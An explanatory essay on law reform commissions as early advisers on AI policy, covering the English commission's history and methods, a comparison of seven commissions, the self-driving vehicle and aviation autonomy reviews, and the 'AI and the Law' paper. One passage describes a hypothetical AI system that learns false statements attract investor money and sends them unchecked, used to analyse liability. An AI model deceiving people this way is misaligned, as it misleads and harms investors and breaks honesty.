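# Standing law reform commissions as a source of early advice on AI policy

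## What law reform commissions are and why AI policy might use them

A law reform commission is a permanent public body that reviews areas of law and recommends changes, but cannot make law. Judges, practising lawyers and law professors usually lead it, and a small legal staff does the research. At the end of a project, the commission reports to a minister, and the report is published. The modern form dates from 1965, when the UK Parliament created one commission for England and Wales and another for Scotland. By 2017 the Commonwealth had at least 60 such bodies, according to *Changing the Law* (2017), the Commonwealth Secretariat's practical guide to law reform.

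Several law reform commissions now work on artificial intelligence. The current programme of the Law Commission of England and Wales includes projects on automated decisions by public bodies and on liability for defective products, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Annual Report 2024/2025* (2025) covers an inquiry into AI in the state's courts and tribunals. The Law Commission of Ontario has published a five-paper series on AI in criminal justice and has projects on deepfakes and workplace surveillance.

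Some of this is anticipatory advice, meaning advice on what the law should be that is given before a technology is widely used or before its harms have reached the courts. The founders of the English commission were concerned instead with old law that nobody had tidied up.

### Origins and duties

Attempts to put someone in charge of English law go back at least to 1593, when Francis Bacon brought Parliament a plan to reduce the number of statutes. In the Law Commission's *Inside Modern Law Reform* (2023), Sir Nicholas Green, who chaired the Commission from 2018 to 2023, describes these attempts as a long run of failures. In 1853 a new Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, asked the Treasury for £3,400 a year, a room, a messenger and some stationery so that five commissioners could put the statute book in order, but nothing came of it. Government departments went on reforming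 the law piecemeal. Royal commissions and departmental committees studied single subjects, and their work sometimes led to "a pigeonhole", as one speaker put it in a debate recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official record (*HL Deb 11 June 1964 vol 258 cc1035-106*, 1964).

Lord Gardiner, Lord Chancellor in the Labour government elected in 1964, made the argument that finally succeeded. He told the House of Lords in Hansard's *HL Deb 01 April 1965 vol 264 cc1140-223* (1965) that things "do not get done unless it is somebody's job to do them", and in England nobody had the job of keeping the law in working order. The Home Office was responsible for the criminal law, but also for prisons, immigration and fire brigades. The Lord Chancellor ran the courts, chose the judges and some 16,000 magistrates, and presided over the House of Lords. Reform therefore waited until a newspaper or a pressure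 group campaigned for it. Gardiner's best example was the maintenance that a deserted wife could claim in her local court. Because "there is no league of deserted wives", he argued, the limit of £2 a week set in 1896 stayed in place through two world wars and a steep fall in the value of money.

England had a part-time alternative in the Law Reform Committee, on which Gardiner had sat for eleven years. Its judges, practitioners and academics met every three months for about an hour and a half at the end of a working day. They took one point at a time and needed a year or two for each. Gardiner valued the committee's reports but thought the arrangement hopeless, saying "You cannot reform the law of England in your spare time". In the House of Commons, Sir Eric Fletcher had already presented the bill as the first concrete government plan for "permanent machinery for keeping the law up to date",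 in Hansard's *HC Deb 08 February 1965 vol 706 cc47-158* (1965).

The opposition raised two doubts that have held up better than most of the debate. Viscount Dilhorne, Gardiner's predecessor as Lord Chancellor, accepted that the law needed reform but said the bottleneck was Parliament, which had time for only a few law reform bills each session. More commissioners would produce more bills without making any of them easier to pass. Gardiner allowed that there was something in this, "but not much". Dilhorne also wanted the commissioners to be free of political bias and confined to "lawyers' law", since otherwise they might stray into policy, which belonged to Parliament.

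The *Law Commissions Act 1965* gives each commission a duty to keep all the law in its field under review, with a view to "its systematic development and reform". That duty includes codification (setting out a whole field of law in one comprehensive statute), removing anomalies, repealing obsolete Acts, reducing the number of separate Acts, and simplifying and modernising the law generally. To do this, a commission must consider proposals it receives, submit programmes of work to the minister, examine the subjects the minister approves, draft proposals for reform, advise government departments, and study the law of other countries.

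That list does not mention technology or forecasting, and most of it concerns existing law, but "development" and "modernisation" can be read broadly. The Law Commission's *How we work* now lists designing "a new legal framework for an emerging technology" among the commission's tasks. The Act gives the commission no power to compel anyone to provide evidence.

### How a project runs

Projects reach the English commission in two ways. Some belong to a programme of law reform, a list that the commission draws up after public consultation and agrees with government. Others start as references, which are formal requests from ministers to study a subject. References suit urgent or newly emerging problems better, because a programme commits staff for years ahead. The Law Commission reports that the consultation on its latest programme, the fourteenth, drew around 500 responses suggesting nearly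 200 topics, and that it chose ten projects. It selects projects based on how strong the need for reform is, how important the issue is, whether money and expertise are available, and whether the subject suits a body of this kind.

Under a 2010 agreement, the Law Commission takes on either sort of project only with Protocol support, a department's formal statement that it seriously intends to reform the law in that area. The commission and the department then agree on the terms of reference, which define what the project may examine. The commission says it tries to keep political decisions out of the terms, or asks ministers to make them first. Its surrogacy project, for instance, examined how to improve the existing system, but not whether the law should ban surrogacy.

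A typical team has one or perhaps two lawyers and a research assistant, working under a senior lawyer and one of the commissioners. They study the present law and its defects, look at how other countries handle the same problem, and talk to people who know the field. They then publish a consultation paper that explains the law, sets out the arguments for and against possible solutions, usually makes provisional proposals, and invites anyone to respond.

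The responses feed a second round of policy work. All five commissioners must review and agree to every formal document, so a specialist has to persuade colleagues from other branches of law. In many projects, drafters on loan from the government's drafting office write a bill while the lawyers write the report. This tests the policy, because a recommendation that sounds sensible in prose may prove impossible to put into a statute. The final report, often 300 to 600 pages long, gives reasons for each recommendation. A medium-sized project costs £350,000 to £400,000.

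After that, the decision passes to the government department sponsoring the project, and then to Parliament. The work on electronic trade documents is a small example of the whole process. A bill of lading entitles its holder to claim a ship's cargo, and English law treated holding one as a matter of physical possession. The law did not recognise possession of intangible things, so an electronic version could not give its holder the same right, even once the technology existed. The commission recommended that the law treat paper and electronic versions alike and drafted a bill, which Parliament passed in 2023. The project cost just under £400,000, and the government's median estimate of the net benefit was £1.14 billion over ten years.

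Not every project calls for legislation. Smart contracts are agreements that computer code carries out wholly or partly by itself. The Law Commission concluded that existing law could cope with them and wrote guidance for users and judges, as its *Over half a century of legal expertise and cutting-edge law reform* (2025) recounts. This is a useful precedent for AI, where any adviser is under pressure to recommend a new Act.

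### Commissions and other advisers

Governments can also get advice on AI from other bodies. A regulator, such as a data protection authority, applies and enforces rules in its field and gives advice as a by-product. An expert panel is a group, often of scientists or engineers, that a government assembles for its knowledge of a subject. It usually has few permanent staff. A royal commission is a formal inquiry into one matter and disbands once it has reported. A legislative committee consists of sitting politicians who question ministers and witnesses and examine bills or current problems.

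The law reform commission is distinctive because it combines permanence, a legal staff and a remit across the whole of the law. The Commonwealth Secretariat stresses continuity because a standing body learns from one project to the next and can keep explaining a report to government for years after publishing it, when a one-off reviewer would no longer be in place.

### Seven commissions compared

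Most law reform commissions are established by statute. A few, in Canadian provinces and Australian states, are institutes that leading legal bodies set up by agreement among themselves. India's government instead creates its commission by order for a fixed term and then renews it, so the commission is permanent only in a loose sense. It is nonetheless older than the English commission, and Gardiner cited it in 1965.

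| Commission | Legal basis | Who appoints members | Who chooses subjects | Staff and funding | Must government reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Law Commissions Act 1965 | Lord Chancellor | Commission proposes a programme and the Lord Chancellor approves it; ministers also make references | About 83 staff; £5.16m core budget, £7.3m total cost (2025–26) | A protocol provides for interim and full responses; the Lord Chancellor must report to Parliament each year |
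| Australia (federal) | Australian Law Reform Commission Act 1996 | Governor-General (full-time members); Attorney-General (part-time) | Attorney-General, sometimes at the commission's suggestion | 25 staff projected for 2025–26; yearly federal grant plus money for particular inquiries | No, but the Attorney-General must table reports within 15 sitting days |
| Victoria | Victorian Law Reform Commission Act 2000 | State governor, on ministers' advice | Attorney-General; the commission may take up smaller community issues itself | Public funding | No |
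| Ontario | Agreement among legal institutions | Largely the founding institutions | Its own board | Legal and academic bodies | No |
| Canada (federal) | Law Commission of Canada Act 1996 | Federal cabinet | Commission, after consulting the Minister of Justice; the minister may also request reports | Federal funding | Yes, the minister must respond to the commission |
| New Zealand | Law Commission Act 1985 | Governor-General, on ministers' advice | Ministers, through a work programme; the commission may also start its own projects | Government funding | Not by statute; a 2009 Cabinet circular sets a process for considering every report |
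| India | Government order, renewed for fixed terms | Central government | Central government and the commission | Government funding | No |

Ministers have the most control over what a law reform commission studies in Australia. Under the *Australian Law Reform Commission Act 1996*, the federal commission works only on matters that the Attorney-General refers to it. The Attorney-General may also change the terms of a reference and decide which reference comes first. If the commission foresaw a problem with AI, it could suggest an inquiry but would have to wait for a reference, whereas New Zealand's commission could begin an inquiry itself.

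Size also stands out in the table. The Australian commission has historically kept about 13 staff and run one inquiry a year, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Corporate Plan 2025–26* (2025). It roughly doubled its staff to run three inquiries in 2025–26. The *2026-27 Budget Staffing Table* (2026) from the CPSU, the main public service union, shows staff numbers then falling from 26 to 23, although Lawyers Weekly's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the government is adding A$10.8 million over four years. A body of that size could take on a large AI inquiry, but little else at the same time.

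England's commission is several times larger, but the 1965 Act fixes the number of commissioners at five, including the chair. Green calls this number a "structural bottleneck" because all five must agree to every document. Standing commissions can also be interrupted. The Law Commission of Canada resumed work in June 2023 after a gap of 17 years (Carolino, 2026, *Law Commission of Canada's 'What We Heard' report covers opportunities*).

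### The case for using commissions on AI

The case for sending AI questions to law reform commissions rests on six premises. All six must be true to justify making a commission the government's first choice of adviser. If only the first five are true, the government still has good reason to use a commission alongside other advisers.

1. AI raises questions that a law reform commission can answer. Some clearly qualify. When an AI system causes harm and no person or company is legally responsible, there is a liability gap, and working out who should pay is ordinary work for lawyers. So is deciding what a public body owes to people affected by automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software, including AI, to make decisions about people or to assist in making them. How dangerous a new AI model is, or how much risk a country should accept for the sake of growth, is much further from a lawyer's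 training. The Commonwealth Secretariat describes law reform as generally starting from the state of the law, where ordinary politics starts from a social or economic problem. Many AI questions start from the problem.

2. The commission is independent. Governments buy AI systems, use them on citizens and court the companies that build them, so ministers have an interest in the answer. The English commissioners are not civil servants, and their agreement with the Ministry of Justice gives the ministry "no involvement in the exercise of the Commissioners' judgement", as the Law Commission records. Against that, ministers appoint the commissioners, approve the programme and supply the money, and past budget cuts pushed the commission towards projects that departments would pay for.

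3. Its consultations find out what it needs to know. A commission of lawyers has to learn about a technology from other people, and the important facts about AI often sit inside a few companies. The English commission has once negotiated its way to secret evidence. During its review of official secrets law, the government at first refused to show it classified material, and eventually let one commissioner and one senior lawyer inspect it, as the Law Commission describes. But the government had asked for that review and wanted a usable report. An AI developer facing new liabilities may see less reason to help.

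4. Governments act on its advice. This is Dilhorne's bottleneck again. Parliament has since added some machinery: the Lord Chancellor must now give Parliament a yearly account of which recommendations the government has carried out, which it has rejected and why, and the UK Government's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* is the tenth of these. Protocol support works from the other end, by screening out projects that no department wants. It may also screen out the early warnings that a department would rather not hear. Jolley (2019), in *Independence and Implementation*, describes the two aims of the title as both "in harmony and in tension", which seems right.

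5. The advice comes in time. Green puts the usual path from the start of a project to legislation at five or six years, while AI developers replace their models within months. The commission's best defence is the technology-neutral rule, a legal rule worded so that it still applies when the technology changes. A rule about who answers for a machine's mistakes might well outlive several generations of machine. A rule about a particular testing method probably would not.

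6. Other bodies do worse. Gardiner's case was comparative from the start, and he had weak competition: overworked departments and a committee that met four times a year. A government with questions about AI today can turn to full-time regulators and to panels of people who build or test the systems. Keeping the whole of the law in order may still be nobody else's job, but plenty of people now have the job of thinking about AI, and a commission has to offer something that they cannot.

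## Advice given before a technology arrives: the case of self-driving vehicles

A law reform commission might work out a legal answer for governments before anyone urgently needs one. The fullest test of that idea is the review of self-driving vehicles that the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission carried out between 2018 and 2022, while companies were still developing the technology. In their full report, the commissions noted that nobody had asked them before for reforms "in anticipation of future technological development".

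### What makes advice anticipatory

Advisers can often give advice about a future technology without predicting what it will do or when, by making the advice conditional. For example, if a car can drive safely with nobody watching the road, the law should not punish the person inside when the car speeds. That advice holds whether such cars arrive in 2025 or 2045.

Mapping gaps in present law is more modest. A lawyer who points out that taxi legislation assumes a human driver has found a gap but has not yet said what should fill it. Reactive reform starts from a harm that people can already see. One report can contain both kinds of advice. For example, the commissions' proposals on advertising were a response to ordinary cars already on sale, whose drivers sometimes trusted driver-assistance features too much.

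In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why early advice is risky, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma, and preferred decisions that people could correct cheaply later.

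The commissions described the same problem with self-driving vehicles. Early or rigid rules could stifle innovation, and late ones could endanger road users. Their answer was close to Collingridge's. They deliberately gave regulators and future ministers more discretion than they would need for a mature industry.

### Three rounds of consultation

In 2018 the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, asked the commissions for the review, according to *Automated Vehicles*, the Law Commission's online account of the project. The terms of reference covered who counts as the driver, how to divide civil and criminal responsibility between a person and an automated system, whether the law needed new offences, and how to protect other road users. They did not cover whether self-driving vehicles were a good idea. The government also kept data protection, cybersecurity and land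 use for itself, although the commissions made a few recommendations on data and security because their scheme could not work without them.

The commissions published three consultation papers. The first, in November 2018, covered safety, liability and the rules of the road, and drew 178 written responses. The second, in October 2019, covered passenger services and drew 109. The third, in December 2020, set out a whole regulatory framework and drew 117. The commissions also held over 350 meetings.

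The commissions changed their proposals in response to the consultations. In 2019 they proposed a licensing scheme for passenger services, separate from the rules for freight and private vehicles. Many consultees found the distinctions too complicated to apply, so the commissions replaced them with a single scheme for every vehicle that travels without a responsible person on board. Respondents to the 2020 paper wanted rules that government could revise easily. The Scottish Law Commission records in the analysis of responses that they also wanted requirements that focused on outcomes "in a technology-neutral way".

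Respondents to the consultation all agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers, but their suggestions for how much safer ranged from 5% to 75%. Some argued that a small improvement would save lives immediately and let the technology get better through use. Others replied that the public would not accept a machine that killed people in the way a bad driver does, or one that reduced deaths overall while putting cyclists at greater risk. The commissions called this a political question, which legal training gave them no special authority to answer, and recommended that the Transport Secretary decide it and publish a safety standard.

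### Who answers for a crash

British road law has one set of rules for how manufacturers design vehicles and another for how drivers behave. An automated driving system belongs in both, because it is equipment that a company fits to a car and it also determines how the car behaves on the road. Once the system is driving, the law can no longer hold a human driver primarily accountable.

The commissions started from research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take part in it, and that they react poorly once their minds wander. Consultees called this the "problem of passivity". The commissions reasoned that if people are bad at noticing a machine's mistakes, the law should not blame them for failing to notice. They concluded that the law should draw a clear line between features that require attention and features that do not, and that responsibility should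 shift at that line.

*Automated Vehicles* (2022), a summary of the joint report by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, classes a feature as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally even when no individual is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The commissions chose not to rely on the six levels of automation that engineers commonly use, because those levels record what a designer intended, while the legal test concerns what a regulator has verified.

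Under the commissions' proposals, a self-driving car may still alert the person in the driving seat to take over. The alert must use sight, sound and touch, and must leave the person enough time to regain awareness of the road. Ten seconds may be adequate, although the evidence is unclear. If the person doesn't respond, the car must reduce the danger itself, at least by stopping in its lane. The person has no duty to respond to anything other than the alert. The commissions rejected a German rule that users must respond to "obvious circumstances" and a French rule that they must respond to emergency vehicles, since someone listening to loud music may not hear a siren.

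The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", with immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, including dangerous driving, speeding and running a red light. The user-in-charge must still hold a licence, stay sober, insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts. The immunity ends when the time for taking over runs out. The commissions also recommended a defence for users who take control in a difficult situation, such as after the car has turned the wrong way into a one-way street, if they drive as well as a competent and careful driver would in the moments that follow.

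Somebody else then has to take the driver's place in law. The commissions gave that role to an "Authorised Self-Driving Entity", the manufacturer or software developer that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation. This company must submit a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe), have the money to organise a recall, and answer to a regulator for how the vehicle drives. If a speed camera records a car doing 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone while the system is driving, the police would refer the matter to the regulator. The regulator would ask the company what went wrong, and could impose a penalty, order a change or withdraw the authorisation. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator would also oversee the journey and deal with breakdowns and collisions.

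Such a system works only if companies tell the regulator the truth. The commissions therefore added a duty of candour, under which a company would commit a crime if it withheld or falsified information relevant to safety. The senior person who signs the safety case could also be prosecuted. The offence would be aggravated if the concealment led to a death or serious injury.

The commissions had less to do on compensation because, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a victim need not prove that anyone was at fault. The vehicle's insurer pays and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The commissions judged that Act "good enough for now". Since the gap in civil liability was already fairly narrow when they reported, they contributed mainly to criminal law and regulation. They also urged a general review of product liability, a subject the Law Commission took up in September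 2025.

### From the report to the road

The UK Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* two years after the report. The Act keeps the core of the scheme: a legal test for self-driving, an authorised company responsible for each vehicle, and immunity for the user-in-charge. It also restricts the marketing of features that no regulator has authorised. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* acknowledges that the Act adopts many of the commissions' recommendations.

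The commissions had wanted ministers to choose a measurable safety standard. The Act instead provides for a statement of safety principles, which ministers must write with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Parliament therefore decided part of the political question of how safe the vehicles should be, rather than leaving it entirely to ministers.

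The other change concerns driverless taxis and buses. The commissions had recommended "interim" permits because too little was known about how to protect passengers from assault or help disabled people board when no driver is present. Operators would run limited services and report each year on what they had learned, to provide the evidence for permanent rules. Parliament created the permits but dropped the word "interim". They can last up to five years, though the government plans to grant the first ones for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*.

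The permit scheme began on 15 May 2026, but civil penalties for breaking its rules did not begin with it, as Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* shows. Most of the framework will take longer. The government was consulting on ten draft safety principles until 9 September 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) puts full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. Nobody can use the immunity that the commissions designed until vehicles can be authorised.

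Even the part of the Act in operation has had little use. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under ordinary private-hire licences. By then, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. Software drives the car, but a licensed driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible. The arrangement relies on a person to monitor the software and intervene, which the commissions thought people do badly, although these drivers are trained professionals.

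Operators have not used the permits, so the permits have not yet produced the evidence the commissions wanted. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), an October report by the elected London Assembly's transport committee, raises much the same unknowns. The committee heard no convincing plan for helping a passenger who is assaulted or has a medical emergency. It noted that the vehicles on trial could not carry wheelchairs, and doubted that safety studies from American cities would apply to London's streets. Several cities in the United States and China already had fully driverless passenger services, but Europe had none.

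The vehicles review succeeded as early advice, because the commissions produced a detailed scheme in time for Parliament to adopt it before driverless services reached Britain. No British court or regulator has yet had to apply the scheme to a serious crash. The commissions kept the law flexible by leaving discretion to regulators, but this also postponed much of the hardest work, which officials were still doing more than four years after the report.

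### Aviation and the decision to wait

The Law Commission began a similar project on aircraft in late 2022, this time without its Scottish counterpart. According to the Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy*, the Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator, asked for the project, and a public research funder paid part of the cost. It covered drones, small passenger aircraft that take off vertically, and the traffic control both would need. The Law Commission published consultation papers in February 2024 and April 2025. It had planned to finish by the end of 2025 (Law Commission, 2024), but published the final report on 20 May 2026.

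The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the summary of that report, divides the recommendations by how soon the law is likely to need them. Drones already had a legal framework, so the short-term advice mostly clarifies definitions. It also calls for legislation to let the regulator certify new traffic services for uncrewed aircraft. For the medium term, when a pilot on the ground may fly a passenger aircraft, the commission kept the duties of an ordinary captain and added some new rules. Passengers must always be able to contact a crew member, for instance, and may restrain a dangerous fellow passenger in an emergency if they cannot reach the pilot. The commission also wanted hijacking law to cover someone who seizes an aircraft remotely.

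Several ideas closely resemble those in the vehicles report. The commission again insisted on clearly separating human control from autonomy. It again gave an organisation duties that would otherwise fall to a human, recommending that the operator of an autonomous drone use an aircraft that can avoid collisions and obey flight restrictions by itself. In both projects it proposed a forum where regulators, industry and others could work out how to adapt traffic rules for machines and recommend changes, but not make them.

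In aviation, however, anyone able to intervene during a flight remains the pilot, with a pilot's responsibilities, even if they intervene only in exceptional cases, whereas a person in a self-driving car can remain ready to take over without being the driver. Professional pilots, unlike motorists, are trained to supervise, and international aviation law already assumes a responsible pilot. Still, someone watching several aircraft on a screen could become passive in the same way as the motorists whom the commissions excused for that reason. The commission left the regulator to decide, case by case, how many aircraft each pilot could oversee.

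The commission was also more willing to withhold recommendations. Some consultees wanted a new legal role of "flight supervisor" for people who oversee several aircraft at once. The commission replied that the role was still too hard to distinguish from that of a remote pilot, and that nobody could define it for every use this early. It made no general proposal for flights that switch between remote and autonomous control, because there was too little information and it lacked expertise in the human factors. It expected no aircraft that use advanced AI to be certified for at least a decade, and thought firm recommendations on certifying them were premature.

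Waiting is less risky in aviation than in most fields because passenger aircraft need the regulator's certification before they can fly, so the law can remain unfinished while engineers learn more. The commission could also rely on existing law that makes airlines and aircraft owners pay for many injuries without proof of fault.

### Short rules and long schemes

The commission has used a much lighter technique for digital property. The Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023, which removed the requirement that a bill of lading be a physical object, specifies what a system must do and does not name blockchain or any other technology. A reliable system must ensure, among other things, that only one person can control the document at a time and that a transfer takes control away from the previous holder. Any technology that meets these requirements can qualify, including one not yet invented.

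The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law that December, is shorter still. English law traditionally sorted personal property into things a person can physically possess and rights a person can enforce in court, such as debts. A crypto-token fits neither category well. Under the Act, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither. The Act leaves judges to decide, as cases arise, which assets qualify and what their owners may do with them.

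Both Acts contain technology-neutral rules, but so does the much longer vehicles Act, whose test for self-driving does not depend on whether a car uses cameras, lasers or some future kind of sensor. A drafter who wants neutral wording must still decide how many supporting provisions to add.

A short rule suits an uncertain technology when existing law would work well once a particular obstacle was removed. Merchants and judges already knew what the holder of a bill of lading could do, so Parliament only had to let the holder use an electronic one, without guessing which technology would win. Mistakes in this field mostly cost money, and courts can correct them. A short rule still leaves some questions open, and in June 2025 the Law Commission published a further consultation paper on cross-border disputes about digital assets and electronic trade documents.

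The longer scheme becomes worthwhile when a technology removes the person on whom the law relied, or when test cases would come only after people had died. A one-line Act allowing cars to drive themselves would have settled a question of legal status without making anyone responsible for inspecting the cars. But a scheme of this size requires regulators, technical standards and further legislation, and its categories may fit the industry badly by the time these are ready. Where officials know too little to design the scheme, temporary permits are a reasonable compromise, provided that companies have a reason to apply for them. London's experience so far suggests that companies may prefer an easier route if the law allows one.

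### From one product to general-purpose AI

Driving was a favourable subject for the commissions. It is a single task, and traffic law already describes in detail how to do it properly. Accident records allow some comparison between machines and people. Motorists already had to buy insurance, government agencies already approved vehicles, and the companies seeking authorisation had a commercial reason to cooperate. The commissions could take a driver's existing duties one by one and decide who should be responsible for each.

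There is no such list for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for writing, programming, advice and many other tasks. A regulator can ask whether a car drives "safely and legally", but it is far less clear what those words would require of a system that both drafts wills and writes software. A commission could write a separate test for each use, but it would then be advising on wills or software, not on AI in general.

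Finding the responsible company is harder for general-purpose AI than for self-driving cars. The maker of a self-driving car can assess the finished vehicle, update it and recall it. With a general-purpose system, one company may train the model, another may build a product on it, and a customer may give the instruction that causes the harm, so each controls part of the result. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. An authorised entity could still help where one organisation controls the whole service, such as a hospital's diagnostic system, but it does not close the liability gap in general.

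Some of the reasoning behind the scheme applies more readily to other uses of AI than the scheme itself does. The problem of passivity is just as serious for an official who approves hundreds of software recommendations a day. A law that requires human review of automated decisions should therefore depend on whether the reviewer has the time and information to notice a mistake. The duty of candour would also suit any field in which the regulator learns about risks mainly from the developer, and it does not require lawmakers to predict how the technology will develop.

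Waiting, as the aviation project did, is the approach least suited to general-purpose AI. Most general-purpose AI reaches the public without anything like an aircraft certificate, so if a government postpones its decision, the technology spreads under existing law. It then sooner reaches the later stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is too entrenched to change easily. A commission that wants to give early advice on general-purpose AI would do better to answer the questions it already can, such as who must disclose a known danger, than to wait until it can design a complete scheme.

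## Which AI questions a law reform commission can answer

The English commission has an informal test for choosing subjects, and some of the most prominent questions about AI would fail it as people usually ask them. In the Law Commission's account of its methods, Green describes the test as three questions, and the commission will probably refuse a subject if the answer to any of them is yes. The first is whether there is only a popular feeling that "something must be done", with no real issue of law to reform. The second is whether the underlying matter is religious or ethical, so that legal analysis cannot solve it or no answer would win broad support. The third is whether the government feels strongly about an idea, perhaps because of a manifesto promise, without evidence that the law needs to change.

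Green admits that "political" is very hard to define because its meaning can change between ministers or even from week to week. The five commissioners rely on an instinct they develop as a group, which outsiders cannot easily check.

Controversy alone does not rule a subject out. Green thinks the commission is often at its best when it reforms a large, complicated system that people strongly disagree about. In its projects on hate crime, intimate images and abusive messages, it had to protect both free speech and vulnerable people. It also had to propose offences that the police could enforce, even though people send billions of messages a day, many of them encrypted.

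### Deciding whether before asking how

A government can make a political subject suitable for a law reform commission by settling the political question first. Government policy already supported surrogacy as one way of having a child when the English and Scottish commissions began to study it. That left them with questions such as who the child's legal parents are. Present law treats the woman who gives birth as the mother, and the intended parents must apply to a court after the birth to become the legal parents. In 2023 the commissions recommended a new route, with checks before conception, that would make the intended parents the legal parents from birth unless the surrogate withdrew her consent.

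Leasehold reform followed the same pattern. A leaseholder owns a home for a fixed number of years, while a landlord keeps the freehold, which is permanent ownership of the land. Ministers decided that leaseholders should pay less to extend a lease or buy the freehold, and asked the English commission how to lower the price while still compensating landlords sufficiently. In a 2020 report the commission set out several ways to calculate a lower price and left ministers to choose among them. Each option would move a different amount of money from landlords to leaseholders, and legal analysis could not show which amount was right.

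The questions of "whether" and "how" always overlap to some extent. The surrogacy team still had to advise on what intended parents may pay a surrogate, and people's views on payment depend partly on what they think of surrogacy. But in both projects, the existing law was working badly and the government had said what it wanted from a better one.

The commission's current AI projects, on product liability and automated decisions by public bodies, also start from existing law. So does a project on emerging technology and the conflict of laws, the rules that determine which country's courts and law govern a dispute. Ministers referred that project separately, according to the Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025).

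### What "AI and the Law" argues

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper published in July 2025, covers a much wider field. It first distinguishes modern AI from older software. Programmers wrote the rules for older software, which made its behaviour fairly predictable, whereas a machine-learning system derives its methods from data. The commission uses "autonomy" for such a system's ability to pursue an objective with little human direction, and "adaptiveness" for the capacity of its outputs to change over time.

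English law cannot hold an AI system responsible because the system has no legal personality, meaning it cannot have rights or duties of its own. A court must instead find a person or company responsible, and if the court cannot, there is a liability gap.

The commission's most troubling example involves crimes that depend on a state of mind. A company lets an AI system write to investors without anyone checking the messages. The system learns that false statements attract more money, and sends them. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, the company commits an offence only if it knew that a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. Nobody at the company knew, so prosecutors would have to prove recklessness by showing that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. That may be hard if the system had performed well in testing. But this gap should narrow as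 people gain experience with AI. The commission calls it well known that AI systems make things up, so a company that sends investors unchecked messages will find it harder to argue that it was unaware of the risk.

Long supply chains complicate civil claims. A hospital misled by a diagnostic system owes its patient a duty of care, but it may have used the system exactly as intended. The firm that prepared the training data may have had more influence on the error, yet a court might find it too remote from the patient to owe a duty. The courts solved a similar problem in 1932. In the Scottish appeal *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the House of Lords allowed a woman who blamed her illness on a snail in her ginger beer to sue the manufacturer, with whom she had no contract. English courts follow the same principle.

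The commission distinguishes two causes of opacity, which is the difficulty of explaining why a system produced a particular output. The first is secrecy, as when a developer protects its methods as trade secrets, and the law can respond by ordering disclosure. The second is that even the developer's own engineers may be unable to interpret the system's mathematics, and a disclosure order would not solve that problem.

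Opacity matters most in public law, where a decision can be unlawful because the official took an irrelevant fact into account, such as a spousal visa applicant's hair colour. A court can ask an official which facts mattered, but it may have no way to establish that an AI system ignored the applicant's hair colour. The commission notes the objection that this is a double standard, since nobody can read an official's motives from their brain activity either. The objection has some force, because officials can also give false reasons, but an official can be cross-examined and their answers compared with a record of the decision.

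Reliance on AI can leave a liability gap even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose a system reads scans better than doctors do, but hidden bias in its training data makes it unreliable for some patients. If the developer tested it fully but missed the bias, and a doctor reasonably followed its advice, a patient could be hurt without anyone having been careless. If a doctor instead overrules an accurate system, a patient might argue that ignoring it was negligent. The commission asks whether courts should work out these duties case by case, regulators should issue guidance, or Parliament should pass a comprehensive Act, but it does not choose between these options.

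### Legal personality for AI systems

One radical way to close liability gaps would be to make the AI system itself a legal person. Companies are already legal persons, as are some temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Each has its own set of rights and duties, so a legislature could let an AI system own assets and be sued without giving it anything resembling human rights.

The Law Commission lists three arguments for giving AI systems legal personality. It would fill the gaps in liability, it might encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' debts, and it might give systems an incentive to behave safely because they could be held liable. But developers could use the system as a "liability shield", and someone would have to ensure it had enough money to pay claims. Parliament would also have to decide which systems qualify, perhaps by their autonomy, awareness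 or intentions, and what counts as reasonable care from a machine that is better than a professional at some tasks and worse at others.

The second argument in favour and the first against describe the same effect, because whatever protects a developer from its system's debts also stops a victim from reaching the developer's money. Compulsory insurance would ensure more directly that victims are paid, as it does for cars. Legal Futures ran the headline *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, but the commission was cautious and thought it unclear whether any existing system was advanced enough to justify the change.

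### Why the paper proposes no reforms

The commission kept the paper general because it wanted to raise awareness and identify the areas that most need reform. A full project would also have needed Protocol support from a department. The paper's own argument provides a better reason for restraint, which is that a liability gap is not automatically a defect in the law. People already suffer accidents for which nobody has to pay, because nobody was at fault. The commission therefore asks whether a particular gap defeats the purpose of imposing liability, and the answer depends on the kind of harm and the field of law.

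The technical descriptions in a general paper of this kind date quickly. The commission wrote that AI models cannot check their answers against an understanding of the world, but conceded in a note that developers were building models that work through problems in steps. The question of who owes a duty to the patient does not depend on these descriptions.

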